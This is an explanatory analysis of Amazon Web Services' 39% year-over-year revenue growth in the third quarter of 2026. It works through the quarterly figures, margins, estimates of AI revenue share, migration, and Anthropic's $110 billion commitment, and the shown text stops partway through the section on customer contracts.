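# Why AWS grew 39% in the third quarter of 2026

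## What Amazon reported and what AWS sells

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the cloud computing business of Amazon, the American retail and technology company. It runs data centers and rents computing power and software to companies, governments and universities. On 29 October 2026, Amazon (2026) published its results for the three months to the end of September, and AWS had grown faster than at any time in nearly five years. Its net sales, Amazon's term for revenue, were $45.98 billion, as Herrera reported in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (2026). That was about $13 billion, or 39.3%, more than the $33.0 billion Amazon (2025) reported for the same quarter of 2025.

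The 39% is year-over-year growth, the change from the same quarter a year earlier. Growth from the previous quarter is much smaller for a business like this one. The year-over-year rate was 37% in the second quarter, so growth sped up. Amazon also gave the result as an annualized run rate of $184 billion, which is one quarter's revenue multiplied by four. AWS has never taken in that much in twelve months; its 2025 revenue was $128.7 billion.

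AWS brought in about 23% of Amazon's sales in the quarter and about 63% of its operating income ($17.8 billion of $28.1 billion). AWS's operating margin (operating income divided by revenue) was close to 39%, up from roughly 35% a year before. AWS also accounted for about three-fifths of the rise in Amazon's total sales. That share is slightly inflated because Amazon had moved Prime Day, its big annual sale, out of the third quarter in most large countries, which slowed retail growth.

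### What AWS sells

The older part of the business is general computing. Customers rent servers from AWS's Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2) for an hour or a year. AWS also sells file storage, databases, and the networking that connects everything. These are the core services, the part of AWS that is not AI. Amazon's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US securities regulator for 2025, describes the buyers as developers and enterprises of all sizes, including start-ups, government agencies and academic institutions. Amazon announced agreements with a similar range of customers alongside its October results, including Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Verizon, NATO and a New York medical center.

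AI work mostly needs different hardware, called AI accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic inside AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, and Amazon designs its own, called Trainium. Accelerators are used for both training and inference. Training builds a model by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting it along the way. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Training comes in large blocks that a developer can plan for, while inference continues for as long as people use the model and grows with their use.

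AWS sells computing power for AI, access to models, and tools for building models and agents. A company that develops its own models can reserve a cluster, a large number of accelerators wired together to work on a single model. A company that only wants to use a model can go to Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from many developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot AI and SpaceXAI. Bedrock charges for each token, a small unit of text that is often a word or part of one, that goes into or comes out of the model. Amazon also lists SageMaker for building models and Strands for building agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks in several steps.

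Amazon said Bedrock's token volume grew nearly 17-fold in a year, and Fortune 500 companies' spending on it grew nearly sevenfold. Amazon gave no starting dollar figure for either, so neither multiple can be converted into a share of the $13 billion. The difference between the multiples also does not show how prices changed, because the token figure covers all customers while the spending figure covers only Fortune 500 companies.

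The line between AI and core services is blurry. An insurer's claims agent, for example, calls a model on Bedrock, but it also fetches photographs from storage, looks up the policy in a database and runs code on an ordinary processor. The tokens are AI revenue, while the rest is core revenue that would not exist without the AI. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that this happens on a large scale. As Millward reported in *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (2026), he described a flywheel in which customers keep applications and data in AWS, run inference close to that data, and then use more computing, storage and networking. Jassy was promoting AWS, but the mechanism is plausible, and it means that growth in core services is not a clean measure of growth without AI.

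### How customers pay, and when a sale becomes revenue

Many customers pay for what they use, as they would for electricity. Others commit to buying a fixed quantity of computing for a set term, or to spending a minimum amount over several years, usually in return for a lower price. Some commitments are now very large. Herrera reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has promised to pay AWS at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses the services.

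The rules for recording revenue limit what could have caused the growth. Amazon records most AWS revenue when the customer uses the service. When a customer has bought a fixed quantity over a term, Amazon records the revenue in equal portions over that term.

In a hypothetical example, one customer uses $2 million worth of servers by the hour in August, and AWS records $2 million of revenue in the third quarter. Another reserves a cluster for three years from 1 July at a total price of $360 million. AWS spreads that revenue evenly over twelve quarters, so it records $30 million in the third quarter, even if the cluster sits idle. If the customer pays the first year's $120 million in advance, AWS still records $30 million for the quarter. The other $90 million goes on the balance sheet as unearned revenue, which is money Amazon has received for services it has yet to provide.

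AWS's backlog is the value of services that customers have contracted for but AWS has not yet delivered or recorded as revenue. Amazon put the backlog at about $244 billion at the end of 2025, counting only contracts with original terms of more than a year, and the average contract had 4.1 years left to run. By the end of September 2026 the backlog had reached $578 billion, as 鲍 reported in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026). A contract enters the backlog when it is signed, but AWS records the revenue later, at a pace that depends partly on how quickly the customer uses what it has bought. The agreements that Amazon announced in October therefore contributed to third-quarter growth only to the extent that customers were already receiving services under them by 30 September.

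AWS's growth came from outside customers. Amazon's shops and its Alexa assistant also need a great deal of computing, but the $45.98 billion excludes that use because Amazon books no internal revenue between the three segments in which it reports results (North America, International and AWS).

Capital spending is the cash a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025. The total includes robots and satellites as well as data centers. Amazon pays for a server immediately but deducts the cost from its profits gradually, over the five or six years it expects to use the machine. A business that is building quickly can therefore report high profits while spending more cash than it brings in. In the year to September, Amazon's operations generated $168.3 billion and its net purchases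 of property and equipment came to roughly $211 billion, which left free cash flow at negative $42.4 billion. Investors noticed, and the shares fell 7% in after-hours trading despite the result at AWS, as D'Innocenzio reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026).

### Four proposed causes, and why they overlap

Explanations of the acceleration come down to four causes.

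New data-center capacity gave AWS more to sell. The industry usually measures capacity, the computing that customers can rent, in gigawatts of electric power because power limits how many chips a site can run. In July, Jassy said added capacity was helping to drive the faster growth, along with the breadth of AWS's services and its security, Fortune (2026) reported. He also told investors that even $220 billion of spending would leave Amazon short of what customers wanted this year, according to ABC News' *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates* (2026). In October, he said customers were "gobbling" up capacity almost as fast as AWS installed it.

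AI workloads, both training and inference, gave customers a reason to buy far more computing than before.

Amazon's own chips may have let AWS offer AI computing more cheaply, or offer more of it, than it could have with Nvidia's processors alone. Trainium is the most important of these chips for AI, while Graviton is a general-purpose processor.

And a few very large AI customers, Anthropic and OpenAI above all, may account for much of the new spending by themselves.

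The 39.3% growth cannot be divided among its causes, because the same sale often falls under several of them. Suppose AWS opens a new building, fills it with Trainium chips and rents all of it to one AI developer for $1 billion a year. That $1 billion counts as revenue from new capacity, from AI, from Amazon's chips and from a large customer. Adding the four together would give $4 billion, when AWS received only $1 billion.

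In its results for the first quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) announced that OpenAI had committed to use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity through AWS. That one contract combines a large customer, an AI workload, and demand for both data centers and Amazon's chips.

The figures that Amazon does report have the same problem. For the first quarter of 2026, it put AWS's AI revenue at a run rate of over $15 billion and its chips business at over $20 billion. Adding them could count some revenue twice, because what customers pay to run models on Trainium plausibly belongs in both. The chips figure also covers Graviton, much of whose work is unrelated to AI, so the two figures overlap only in part.

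A stricter approach would be to estimate how much revenue AWS would have lost without each cause. This is closer to what people usually mean by a cause, but the estimates depend on what would have happened instead.

- If AWS had opened no new data centers, most of the growth would probably have been impossible, given how little spare capacity Jassy described.
- If Trainium did not exist, AWS could have bought more accelerators from Nvidia, perhaps later and at a higher price. The loss would then be smaller than the revenue that runs on Trainium.
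- If Anthropic had gone elsewhere, other customers might have taken some of its machines. How many would depend on whether they could use the same chips and would pay a similar price.

Neither these answers nor the simple tallies have to add up to $13 billion. When a business is short of capacity, its revenue depends on both demand and supply, so removing either one removes much of the same revenue.

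Some of the growth may also have little to do with AI or its largest customers. Companies are still moving ordinary software out of their own server rooms, and Jassy said about 85% of the world's IT spending remains on customers' own premises. A bank that moves its mainframe to AWS needs capacity, and may well run on Graviton, but counts of AI workloads would not include it.

Amazon doesn't break down AWS revenue by cause. Its segment results give one figure for AWS's net sales and one for its operating income, with no separate lines for Bedrock, Trainium or the ten biggest customers. Evidence about the causes has to come from other sources. Executives talk about AI revenue and capacity on earnings calls, though they choose which numbers to give. Customers' contracts and filings can be more exact, but each covers a single customer. One such filing, Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market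 listing, became public in the same week as Amazon's results. Outsiders can try to establish the size and power supply of data centers, and there are specifications and shipment figures for the chips. Rivals' results help to separate what was specific to AWS from what affected the whole industry, and earlier forecasts show which explanations people held before they knew the results.

The closest thing to an official explanation in the annual report is one sentence about 2025, when AWS grew 20%. Amazon attributed that growth mainly to increased customer usage, partly offset by pricing changes that came chiefly from long-term contracts. So usage grew faster than revenue, and the large commitments that filled the backlog also lowered prices. The sentence does not explain why customers used so much more.

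## The accounts: how growth rose from 17% to 39%

AWS was growing 17% a year at the start of 2025. The yearly rate then rose for six quarters in a row, as 鲍 noted, and reached 39.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The growth rates below come from the six quarters of AWS revenue that Amazon (2026) published with its results for the second quarter of 2026, and from the October results for the seventh.

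| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Added since previous quarter ($ billion) | Quarter-on-quarter growth | That pace kept up for a year | Year-over-year growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 29.27 | 0.5 | 1.7% | 6.9% | 17% |
| Q2 2025 | 30.87 | 1.6 | 5.5% | 23.8% | 17.5% |
| Q3 2025 | 33.01 | 2.1 | 6.9% | 30.6% | 20.2% |
| Q4 2025 | 35.58 | 2.6 | 7.8% | 35.0% | 23.6% |
| Q1 2026 | 37.59 | 2.0 | 5.6% | 24.6% | 28.4% |
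| Q2 2026 | 42.23 | 4.6 | 12.4% | 59.4% | 36.8% |
| Q3 2026 | 45.98 | 3.7 | 8.9% | 40.5% | 39.3% |

Of the $13 billion that AWS added in a year, about $8.4 billion, nearly two-thirds, came in the last two quarters.

### Four quarters multiplied together

Revenue went from $33.0 billion to $46.0 billion in four quarterly steps. Each step builds on the one before, so the yearly rate is their product:

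1.078 × 1.056 × 1.124 × 1.089 ≈ 1.393

Adding the four percentages gives only 34.7%. The remaining 4.6 points are growth on top of earlier growth.

Each new quarter adds a factor to this chain and drops the one from a year earlier. In July the chain ran from the third quarter of 2025 (1.069) to the second quarter of 2026 (1.124), and the product was 1.368. (Jassy gave the rate as 36.7%, a tenth of a point below the rate calculated from published revenues.) In October 1.089 replaced 1.069, and the other three factors stayed the same. The yearly rate therefore rose from 36.8% to 39.3% entirely because an 8.9% quarter replaced a 6.9% quarter.

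The difference is small in dollars. If AWS had grown 6.9% again, its revenue would have been about $45.15 billion and the yearly rate would have stayed at 36.8%. The acceleration therefore added about $0.8 billion, less than 2% of the quarter's revenue. Growth of $13 billion in a year needs a large cause or several causes, but a fairly minor one could have produced the latest rise in the growth rate.

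### Faster and slower at once

Amazon announced that AWS's year-on-year growth in the third quarter was its fastest in nearly five years. But quarter-on-quarter growth fell from 12.4% in the second quarter to 8.9% in the third, and the revenue added fell from $4.6 billion to $3.7 billion.

Both descriptions are correct because they use different comparisons. The yearly growth rate rose because AWS revenue grew 8.9% from the second quarter to the third, compared with 6.9% over the same period a year earlier. The quarterly growth rate fell because it had been 12.4% in the second quarter. If AWS had grown 12.4% again, third-quarter revenue would have been about $47.5 billion and the yearly rate close to 44%.

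Compounding a quarter's growth over four quarters makes it comparable to the yearly figure. (The annualized run rate is different and doesn't measure growth.) Compounded this way, AWS grew at a rate of 59% a year in the second quarter and 40.5% in the third. That was a sharp slowdown, but still slightly faster than its average growth over the previous year.

The calendar complicates this. AWS charges for many of its services by the hour or the second, and quarters differ in length: 90 days in the first quarter of 2026, 91 in the second and 92 in the third. Year-over-year growth is unaffected, since it compares quarters of equal length, but quarter-on-quarter growth is not. Revenue per day grew by the following amounts:

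- 7.8% in the fourth quarter of 2025
- 8.0% in the first quarter of 2026
- 11.1% in the second quarter
- 7.7% in the third quarter

After this adjustment, the dip at the start of 2026 disappears, and growth is steady at around 8% a quarter apart from one burst in the spring. The adjustment is somewhat too large, because an extra day may add nothing to the revenue from fixed-term commitments. Adjusted growth in the third quarter was 7.7%, which compounds to about 34.5% a year, compared with 40.5% without the adjustment. The underlying pace lies somewhere between the two. Amazon has projected growth of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, but the third quarter alone doesn't establish that AWS was already growing that fast.

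The spring burst will also stay in the yearly growth rate until Amazon reports on the second quarter of 2027. If revenue per day kept growing at 7.7% a quarter, the yearly rate would hold at about 39% until that report, then drop to about 34.5%.

### The last time AWS grew this fast

Readers can check Amazon's "nearly five years" by counting back through its announcements. When AWS grew 24% in the fourth quarter of 2025, Amazon (2026) called it the fastest growth in 13 quarters, which goes back to the third quarter of 2022. For the 28% growth of early 2026, Amazon (2026) counted 15 quarters, back to the second quarter of 2022. The 36.7% that Jassy gave in July was the fastest in 18 quarters, which goes back to the fourth quarter of 2021.

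AWS had revenue of about $17.8 billion in that quarter, up about 39.5% from $12.7 billion a year earlier. That growth rate is about 0.2 percentage points higher than 39.3%, and the quarter ended four and three-quarter years before the end of September 2026, so Amazon's description is narrowly correct.

AWS added about $5 billion to its quarterly revenue in the year to late 2021 and $13 billion in the year to September 2026, roughly 2.6 times as much. The recent increase is about as large as AWS's entire revenue in the last quarter of 2020. To match an earlier growth rate at its larger size, AWS has to find customers for far more new computing and have the machines to serve them.

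### Price and quantity

Revenue can rise because customers use more or pay more for what they use. Exchange rates can also raise it, since AWS sells in many countries and Amazon reports in dollars, but their effect was negligible. Through the second quarter of 2026, Amazon's growth rates for AWS with and without currency effects were the same to the nearest percentage point.

The best evidence on price comes from Amazon's quarterly report for January to March, *Form 10-Q* (2026). Amazon said AWS sales grew 28% because customers used more, and that pricing changes offset part of the gain. It had given the same explanation for growth in 2025.

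Revenue grew by a factor of 1.284, which is the change in price multiplied by the change in usage. If prices on balance fell, usage must have grown by more than 28%. With prices 5% lower, for example, usage would have grown 35%. Amazon doesn't disclose the price change, so the filing supports only the conclusion that usage grew faster than revenue, not an estimate of how much faster.

Some of the growth in "usage" could also reflect a shift toward more expensive kinds of computing. An hour on a server full of AI accelerators costs many times as much as an hour on a small general-purpose machine. A customer who switches from the small machine to the accelerators pays more for the same number of hours, even though no price has changed. Amazon has no obvious place to report that increase except under usage, and readers can't separate it from ordinary growth in volume using the filing.

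The filing also covers only January to March, before the two quarters that brought in most of the added revenue. Discounts on long contracts still outweighed any price increases then, but that may have changed in the summer, when customers were competing for scarce machines. Either way, AWS could have been charging more for accelerators while giving discounts elsewhere.

If AWS had charged 15% more for every AI service in the second quarter than a year earlier, and had lost no business as a result, the higher prices would explain about $0.8 billion of its $11.4 billion year-over-year increase in revenue. This rough estimate is based on Amazon's figure for AWS's AI business, an annualized run rate of more than $25 billion, or a little over $6 billion for the quarter. Prices would have had to rise much further, or on core services too, to explain most of the growth.

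But lifting the yearly growth rate from 36.8% to 39.3% also took about $0.8 billion. A price rise in July that added that much revenue could have produced the entire third-quarter acceleration. The accounts show no sign of such a rise, but they don't rule it out.

### The operating margin

AWS's operating income rose 55% in the third quarter, from $11.43 billion a year earlier to $17.77 billion, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Revenue rose 39% and operating expenses about 31%, so the operating margin widened by four percentage points. AWS kept about 49 cents of each additional dollar of revenue as operating income.

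| Quarter | Operating income ($ billion) | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 11.5 | 39.5% |
| Q2 2025 | 10.2 | 32.9% |
| Q3 2025 | 11.4 | 34.6% |
| Q4 2025 | 12.5 | 35.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 14.2 | 37.7% |
| Q2 2026 | 16.6 | 39.4% |
| Q3 2026 | 17.8 | 38.6% |

The highest margin in the table was in the first quarter of 2025, when growth was slowest. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, expenses rose 10%, faster than revenue, so the margin slipped. The comparison with a year earlier is impressive partly because the starting point was weak.

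Part of that weakness was a one-off. Amazon's operating income in the third quarter of 2025 included $4.3 billion of special charges, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Of this, $2.5 billion was a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, over Prime subscriptions, which are unrelated to AWS. The other $1.8 billion was mostly for severance, and some of it probably fell on AWS. If AWS bore a third, its margin without the charge would have been about 36.5%, and the charge would explain half of the four-point improvement. To explain all of it, AWS's share would have to be about $1.3 billion, which seems a lot for one segment of a company with more than 1.5 million employees, though AWS's engineers are highly paid.

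The second quarter of 2026 may have had a one-off in the other direction. Amazon buys electricity under contracts that can run for 20 years, and accounting rules require it to revalue some of them every quarter as expected power prices change. The gain or loss is recorded in operating expenses, although no customer has paid anything. Amazon described the first-quarter effect as insignificant. But in July it said its third-quarter profit forecast assumed no impact from revaluing energy contracts, a condition absent from its February and April forecasts. That suggests the revaluations had become large enough to matter.

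Changes in the value of the energy contracts could easily affect AWS's margin. The contracts covered about 200 million megawatt-hours at the end of March, so a change of $1 per megawatt-hour would be worth around $200 million before discounting, or about half a percentage point of AWS's second-quarter margin if all of it were recorded there. The timing also suggests a gain. Amazon's stock-based pay jumps in the second quarter, and in 2026 it rose from $4.0 billion to $6.0 billion across the company. AWS's margin fell sharply at that point in 2025 but rose in 2026. A gain on energy contracts would help to explain the rise, and would make the third-quarter dip look less like a real deterioration. This is an inference, and faster revenue growth may explain more of the rise.

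But depreciation, the gradual deduction of equipment costs from profits, is reducing AWS's margin and will keep doing so. AWS's depreciation and amortization rose from $4.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $7.3 billion a year later, or from 15% of revenue to 19%. That rise made up half of the increase in AWS's expenses. The margin fell by less than two percentage points because other costs, such as staff and electricity, grew more slowly than revenue.

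The margin is mainly useful for ruling out the explanation that AWS as a whole increased its revenue by selling computing at a loss. But AWS could have earned thin profits on large AI contracts and very good ones on storage and databases, and the overall margin would look the same.

### Same figures, different causes

Amazon would report the same $42.2 billion in AWS revenue whether the growth came from one customer or from thousands. If AWS gave one AI developer a huge cluster of accelerators under a long contract in April, revenue would jump when the contract began and then stay level until the next cluster was ready, so a slower quarter would follow a very fast one. If thousands of companies instead put AI agents to work in the spring and each spent a little more on models, storage and databases, their bills could add up to the same $4.6 billion increase.

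The single burst in the second quarter fits the first explanation better, since thousands of independent decisions tend to produce a smoother curve. But this is weak evidence, because a new building can release a lot of capacity at once to many waiting customers, which would produce the same burst. The slower third quarter is also weak evidence that demand is weakening. When customers take machines almost as fast as AWS installs them, quarterly revenue follows the uneven timing of deliveries.

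Any explanation has to fit the dates in the accounts. Companies have been moving their ordinary software to AWS for well over a decade, so that migration cannot account for a 12% jump in one quarter unless it suddenly sped up. Something changed in the spring of 2026, in what customers wanted or in what AWS could deliver. Finding out which requires knowing who used the additional computing and what they ran on it.

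## Executives' statements: how much of the growth came from AI

Andy Jassy's explanation is that AI and ordinary computing grew together, because customers who come for one end up buying the other. He took the name for his flywheel from Jim Collins's management book *Good to Great*, where it means a process in which each step makes the next one easier. 鲍 published a Chinese translation of the October 2026 earnings call, made with AI assistance, that sets out the steps more fully than English news reports do:

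1. Companies move their applications and data to AWS because of its features, security and reliability.
2. They want to run AI models close to those applications and data, so they buy inference from AWS too.
3. The AI work uses core services. Agents call on other software to carry out their tasks, and developers refining a model need ordinary servers as well as accelerators.
4. AWS puts some of the money back into its services, which attracts more customers.

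In his 2026 letter to Amazon shareholders, Jassy gave latency, the delay in sending information back and forth, as the reason for running inference where the data is stored. This is a weak reason for chatbots, because a model can take several seconds to write an answer and a trip to another company's data center might add a few hundredths of a second. It is a better reason for agents, because an agent that looks things up 200 times, with a delay of 0.03 seconds each time, loses six seconds. Security rules and the fees that cloud companies charge for moving data out probably matter at least as much as latency.

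The flywheel account fits a bank or a retailer with years of records in AWS, but it fits AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI much less well because they mainly need a provider with enough accelerators. Jassy seems to accept this difference. On the July call, he described AI demand as a barbell with the AI labs at one end, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). He expected the middle, ordinary companies' own AI applications, to become the largest part, but said he didn't know whether it would follow the labs' "wildly steep trajectory". Much of AWS's AI revenue may therefore have come from customers who were not drawn by the flywheel.

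### The AI revenue figures

Amazon has given dollar figures for AWS's AI revenue for only two quarters, both in 2026. In October 2025 an analyst at the investment bank Baird asked how AI growth compared with growth in core infrastructure. Jassy credited both AI and companies' migration to the cloud, according to StockStory's *5 revealing analyst questions from Amazon's Q3 earnings call*.

The shareholder letter put AI revenue at a run rate of over $15 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In July, Amazon (2026) said the run rate had passed $25 billion in the second quarter and was growing at a triple-digit percentage rate, so it had at least doubled in a year. Jassy's prepared remarks on AWS in October, in 鲍's translation, include no new dollar figure.

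"Over" $15 billion probably meant only slightly over. Jassy called the figure nearly 260 times AWS's run rate three years after its launch, which was $58 million, and 260 times $58 million is $15.1 billion. (He may just have divided the round number, of course.)

AWS's annual run rate for AI revenue rose from $15 billion in the first quarter to $25 billion in the second, or from $3.75 billion to $6.25 billion a quarter. The increase of about $2.5 billion was about 54% of the $4.6 billion in quarterly revenue that AWS added overall. Core services added the other $2.1 billion, growing around 6% from the first quarter.

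AI's share of the $13.0 billion that AWS added in the year to September can't be calculated exactly, because Amazon hasn't published its AI revenue for the third quarter of 2025 or of 2026. If AI revenue never shrank, the known figures imply that its run rate was at most about $15 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and at least $25 billion a year later. The 2026 run rate could have reached $40 billion only if all the revenue that AWS added over the summer came from AI.

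| AI run rate, Q3 2025 ($ billion) | AI run rate, Q3 2026 ($ billion) | AI's share of the $13.0 billion increase | Implied growth in core services |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 19% | 36% |
| 12 | 30 | 35% | 28% |
| 10 | 33 | 44% | 24% |
| 7 | 36 | 56% | 18% |
| 0 | 40 | 77% | 9% |

In the middle row, AI revenue rises from $2.5 billion a quarter to $8.25 billion. This $5.75 billion increase is 44% of AWS's total increase of $13.0 billion. Revenue from everything else AWS sells rises 24%, from $30.5 billion to $37.7 billion.

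The $33 billion estimate is based on the assumption that AI made up about the same share of added revenue in the summer as in the spring. The $10 billion is a guess at AI's run rate in the third quarter of 2025. AI revenue at least doubled in the year to the second quarter of 2026, so its run rate in the second quarter of 2025 was at most about $12.5 billion. If the run rate grew steadily from a starting point between $5 billion and $10 billion to $15 billion by early 2026, it would have been $7 billion to $11 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

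The top and bottom rows are hard to believe. A 19% share would mean that AI revenue did not grow from the summer of 2025 until early 2026, or in the summer of 2026. A 77% share would mean that AWS had no AI revenue in 2025. A share between a third and a little over half is much more likely.

This range depends on Amazon's AI figures being close to the round numbers it announced, and on Amazon having multiplied a quarter's AI revenue by four, as it does for AWS as a whole. Some companies multiply the latest month by twelve instead. If Amazon did that, and AI revenue grew steadily through the spring, AI revenue in the second quarter was about $5.3 billion rather than $6.25 billion.

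In the middle row, AI contributes about 17 percentage points of AWS's 39% growth and core services contribute 22. The contribution from core services alone is larger than AWS's entire growth rate in early 2025, which was 17%. Growth in core services must have sped up if AI's share of the increase was below about 57%. AI sales alone would then be too small to explain AWS's acceleration from 17% to 39%.

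### Bedrock's multiples

Amazon describes the growth of Bedrock almost entirely in multiples, and it has changed the comparison each quarter:

- In April, Jassy said customers' spending had risen 170% from the previous quarter, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).
- In July, Amazon said customers had spent more in the second quarter than in all earlier quarters combined.
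- In October, Amazon said Fortune 500 companies were spending nearly seven times as much as a year earlier, and that total token volume was up nearly 17-fold.

Together, the April and July statements imply a minimum growth rate for Bedrock in the second quarter of 2026. If spending in the last quarter of 2025 was one unit, a 170% rise brought it to 2.7 units in the first quarter of 2026, and it must have exceeded 3.7 units in the second. Spending therefore grew at least 37% between the first and second quarters, and at least 73% of Bedrock's second-quarter revenue had been added since the last quarter of 2025.

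But nobody outside Amazon knows the dollar amounts behind the sevenfold growth in spending. Spending could have grown from $20 million a quarter to $140 million, which would account for less than 1% of AWS's $13.0 billion increase, or from $500 million to $3.5 billion, which would account for 23%. A dollar figure for either year would show how much it contributed. Jassy came closest to giving one when he called Bedrock the fastest-growing multibillion-dollar service in AWS's history, as Millward reported. If that means a run rate of at least $2 billion, Bedrock brings in at least $500 million a quarter. Nearly all of that would be new, but it would make up only about 4% of the increase. "Multibillion" could also mean several times as much.

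The sevenfold rise in spending covers only Fortune 500 companies, while the 17-fold rise in tokens covers all customers, so dividing one by the other does not show that the price of a token fell by 59%. Suppose that a year ago Fortune 500 companies together used 100 tokens, all other customers together used another 100, and each token cost one cent. If the Fortune 500 companies now use 700 tokens and the others 2,700, still at one cent each, total volume has grown 17-fold, from 200 tokens to 3,400, and Fortune 500 spending has risen sevenfold.

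Dividing the two would be unreliable even if both covered the same customers, because models on Bedrock differ widely in price. A customer who moves routine work to a cheaper model pays less per token even if no prices have changed.

Jassy's statement that inference makes up "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue is more useful, because Amazon has partly disclosed the total. At an annual run rate of $33 billion for AI, inference would bring in more than $4 billion a quarter. That includes revenue from AI developers that rent accelerators to serve their own products and from companies that use models through Bedrock. Jassy also said that enterprises were still very early in using inference at scale. If he was right, AI developers probably account for much of the inference revenue, and so for much of the growth that could be mistaken for ordinary companies adopting AI.

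### Core services and the processors behind AI

Jassy said in October that revenue from core computing and storage had grown at its fastest rate in years, according to ServerNews' *AWS нарастила выручку на 39 %, но ускорили развитие и конкуренты* (2026), which cited CNBC. He gave no growth rate, but the claim is consistent with the limited AI figures. If core services grew 24%, as in the middle row of the table, that was probably their fastest growth since 2022, given AWS's overall growth rates in between.

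The claim also makes it less likely that AI accounted for three-quarters of the increase, because core revenue would then have been flat over the summer. It doesn't help much in choosing among the three middle rows.

However, core growth can include growth caused by AI. *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reported in July that demand for AI was also contributing to growth in AWS's core business. One reason is reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and software adjusts the model based on how well it does. To train a model to write code, for example, developers use accelerators to generate thousands of programs and ordinary processors (CPUs) to run them and check whether they work. The accelerators then use the scores to update the model, and the cycle repeats.

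Agents use CPUs after training too. Millward reported that customers of AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, deployed twice as many agents in the third quarter as in the previous three quarters combined. But this count doesn't measure how much computing each agent uses, and most of them may do very little work.

Demand for CPUs is better evidence. In April, Jassy said Meta had committed to using tens of millions of cores of Amazon's Graviton CPUs, partly for the work behind AI agents, according to MarketBeat. (A core is the part of a processor that carries out instructions, and one chip has many.) In the shareholder letter, he said two large customers had asked to buy all of AWS's Graviton capacity for 2026, and AWS had refused. He didn't say what they wanted it for, but two companies are unlikely to need that many processors just for ordinary work such as payroll and websites.

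Amazon doesn't explain whether a CPU rented for reinforcement learning counts as AI revenue or core revenue. If it counts as core, the table understates how much of the growth depended on AI. In the middle row, core services added about $7.2 billion. If AI work caused a quarter of that, AI accounted for 58% of AWS's total increase rather than 44%. If it caused half, AI accounted for 72%. Jassy's account implies that the effect is substantial, but he didn't quantify it.

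Profit margins provide a rough check on whether core services grew as strongly as Jassy said. He told investors that AI margins were "rapidly improving" and ahead of where core margins had been at a similar stage, which suggests they are still lower than core margins are now. If nearly all the growth had come from lower-margin AI work, it would have tended to reduce AWS's overall margin, but that margin widened over the year. The increase is consistent with strong core growth, but Amazon's severance charge in 2025 and savings elsewhere could also explain it.

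### Migration from customers' own data centers

Companies moving existing software out of their own data centers are the clearest source of growth that doesn't depend on AI. Jassy expects most of the 85% of IT spending that is still outside the cloud to move there over the next 10 to 20 years. He said customers were now moving mainframes and storage networks, which many in the industry had thought would never move to the cloud.

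His timetable gives a rough estimate of how much growth could come from migration. If the cloud's share of IT spending rose from 15% to 85% and total IT spending stayed level, the cloud business would become about 5.7 times as large. That is growth of about 9% a year over 20 years, or about 19% a year over 10. If AWS kept its share of the cloud market, those rates would add between $2.8 billion and $5.8 billion in a year to the $30.5 billion of core revenue in the table's middle row, or 21% to 45% of AWS's increase.

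Migration to the cloud could account for a lot of the growth, but it could have raised the growth rate only if companies started moving their software faster. The large amount of software that hasn't moved yet isn't evidence that they did, because the amount was just as large a year earlier.

Jassy said migrations had sped up, helped by AI tools that make old systems easier to move. One of these tools, AWS Transform, had saved customers more than 1.56 million hours of manual work by April, according to MarketBeat. At 2,000 hours per person, that is a year's work for about 780 people. This is small for a business that adds billions of dollars in a quarter, although saving a few hours could speed up a migration worth far more than the work saved. Amazon hasn't said how much revenue it earns from the migrated systems.

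The tools also make it harder to separate migration from AI. A company might move its mainframe now because AI has made the job cheaper, or because it wants its data where a model can use it. In either case, AWS may record core revenue that would have come later, or not at all, without AI.

### How much weight the statements can bear

Jassy and his colleagues can see what every AWS customer buys, which outside analysts can't, and they face legal penalties if they mislead investors about important facts. Inventing an AI business with a run rate of $25 billion would be reckless. The figure is therefore a solid basis for estimating AI's share, though it depends on what Amazon counts as AI.

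The law constrains vaguer statements less. "Fastest in years" has to be true in some sense, but Amazon can choose which services count as core and how many years it means. The flywheel is an interpretation, so a court could hardly find it false. US law also gives companies more protection for forecasts that prove wrong if they attach suitable warnings. Dave Fildes, Amazon's head of investor relations, began the April call with a long list of such warnings.

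Jassy also had a reason to emphasize core growth and a wide range of customers, whether these explained most of the acceleration or only some of it. Amazon's heavy spending worries its investors, and the flywheel gives them a reason to expect lasting demand from many kinds of customer. Millward reported that on the October call Jassy contrasted AWS with companies that are "primarily hosting GPUs or renting short-term data center capacity".

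Jassy gave no AI figure in his October remarks, and the reason is unclear. AI growth may have slowed over the summer, or Amazon may have preferred to talk about Bedrock and the backlog of signed contracts. Jassy called that $578 billion backlog diversified, but it could include many customers and still get most of its value from two. Amazon's statements about AI revenue don't separate Anthropic and OpenAI from other customers.

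## Contracts and customers' filings: Anthropic, OpenAI and the order backlog

Anthropic is the only very large AWS customer whose bills outsiders can estimate, because it had to disclose its computing costs before selling shares to the public. It published its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October, three days before Amazon's results. A week later it added its third-quarter figures in an amendment.

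Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with AWS between May 2026 and April 2036, and must pay Amazon the difference if it spends less (a "true-up"). It can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Spread evenly, the minimum comes to $2.75 billion a quarter, which would be 6% of AWS's third-quarter revenue.

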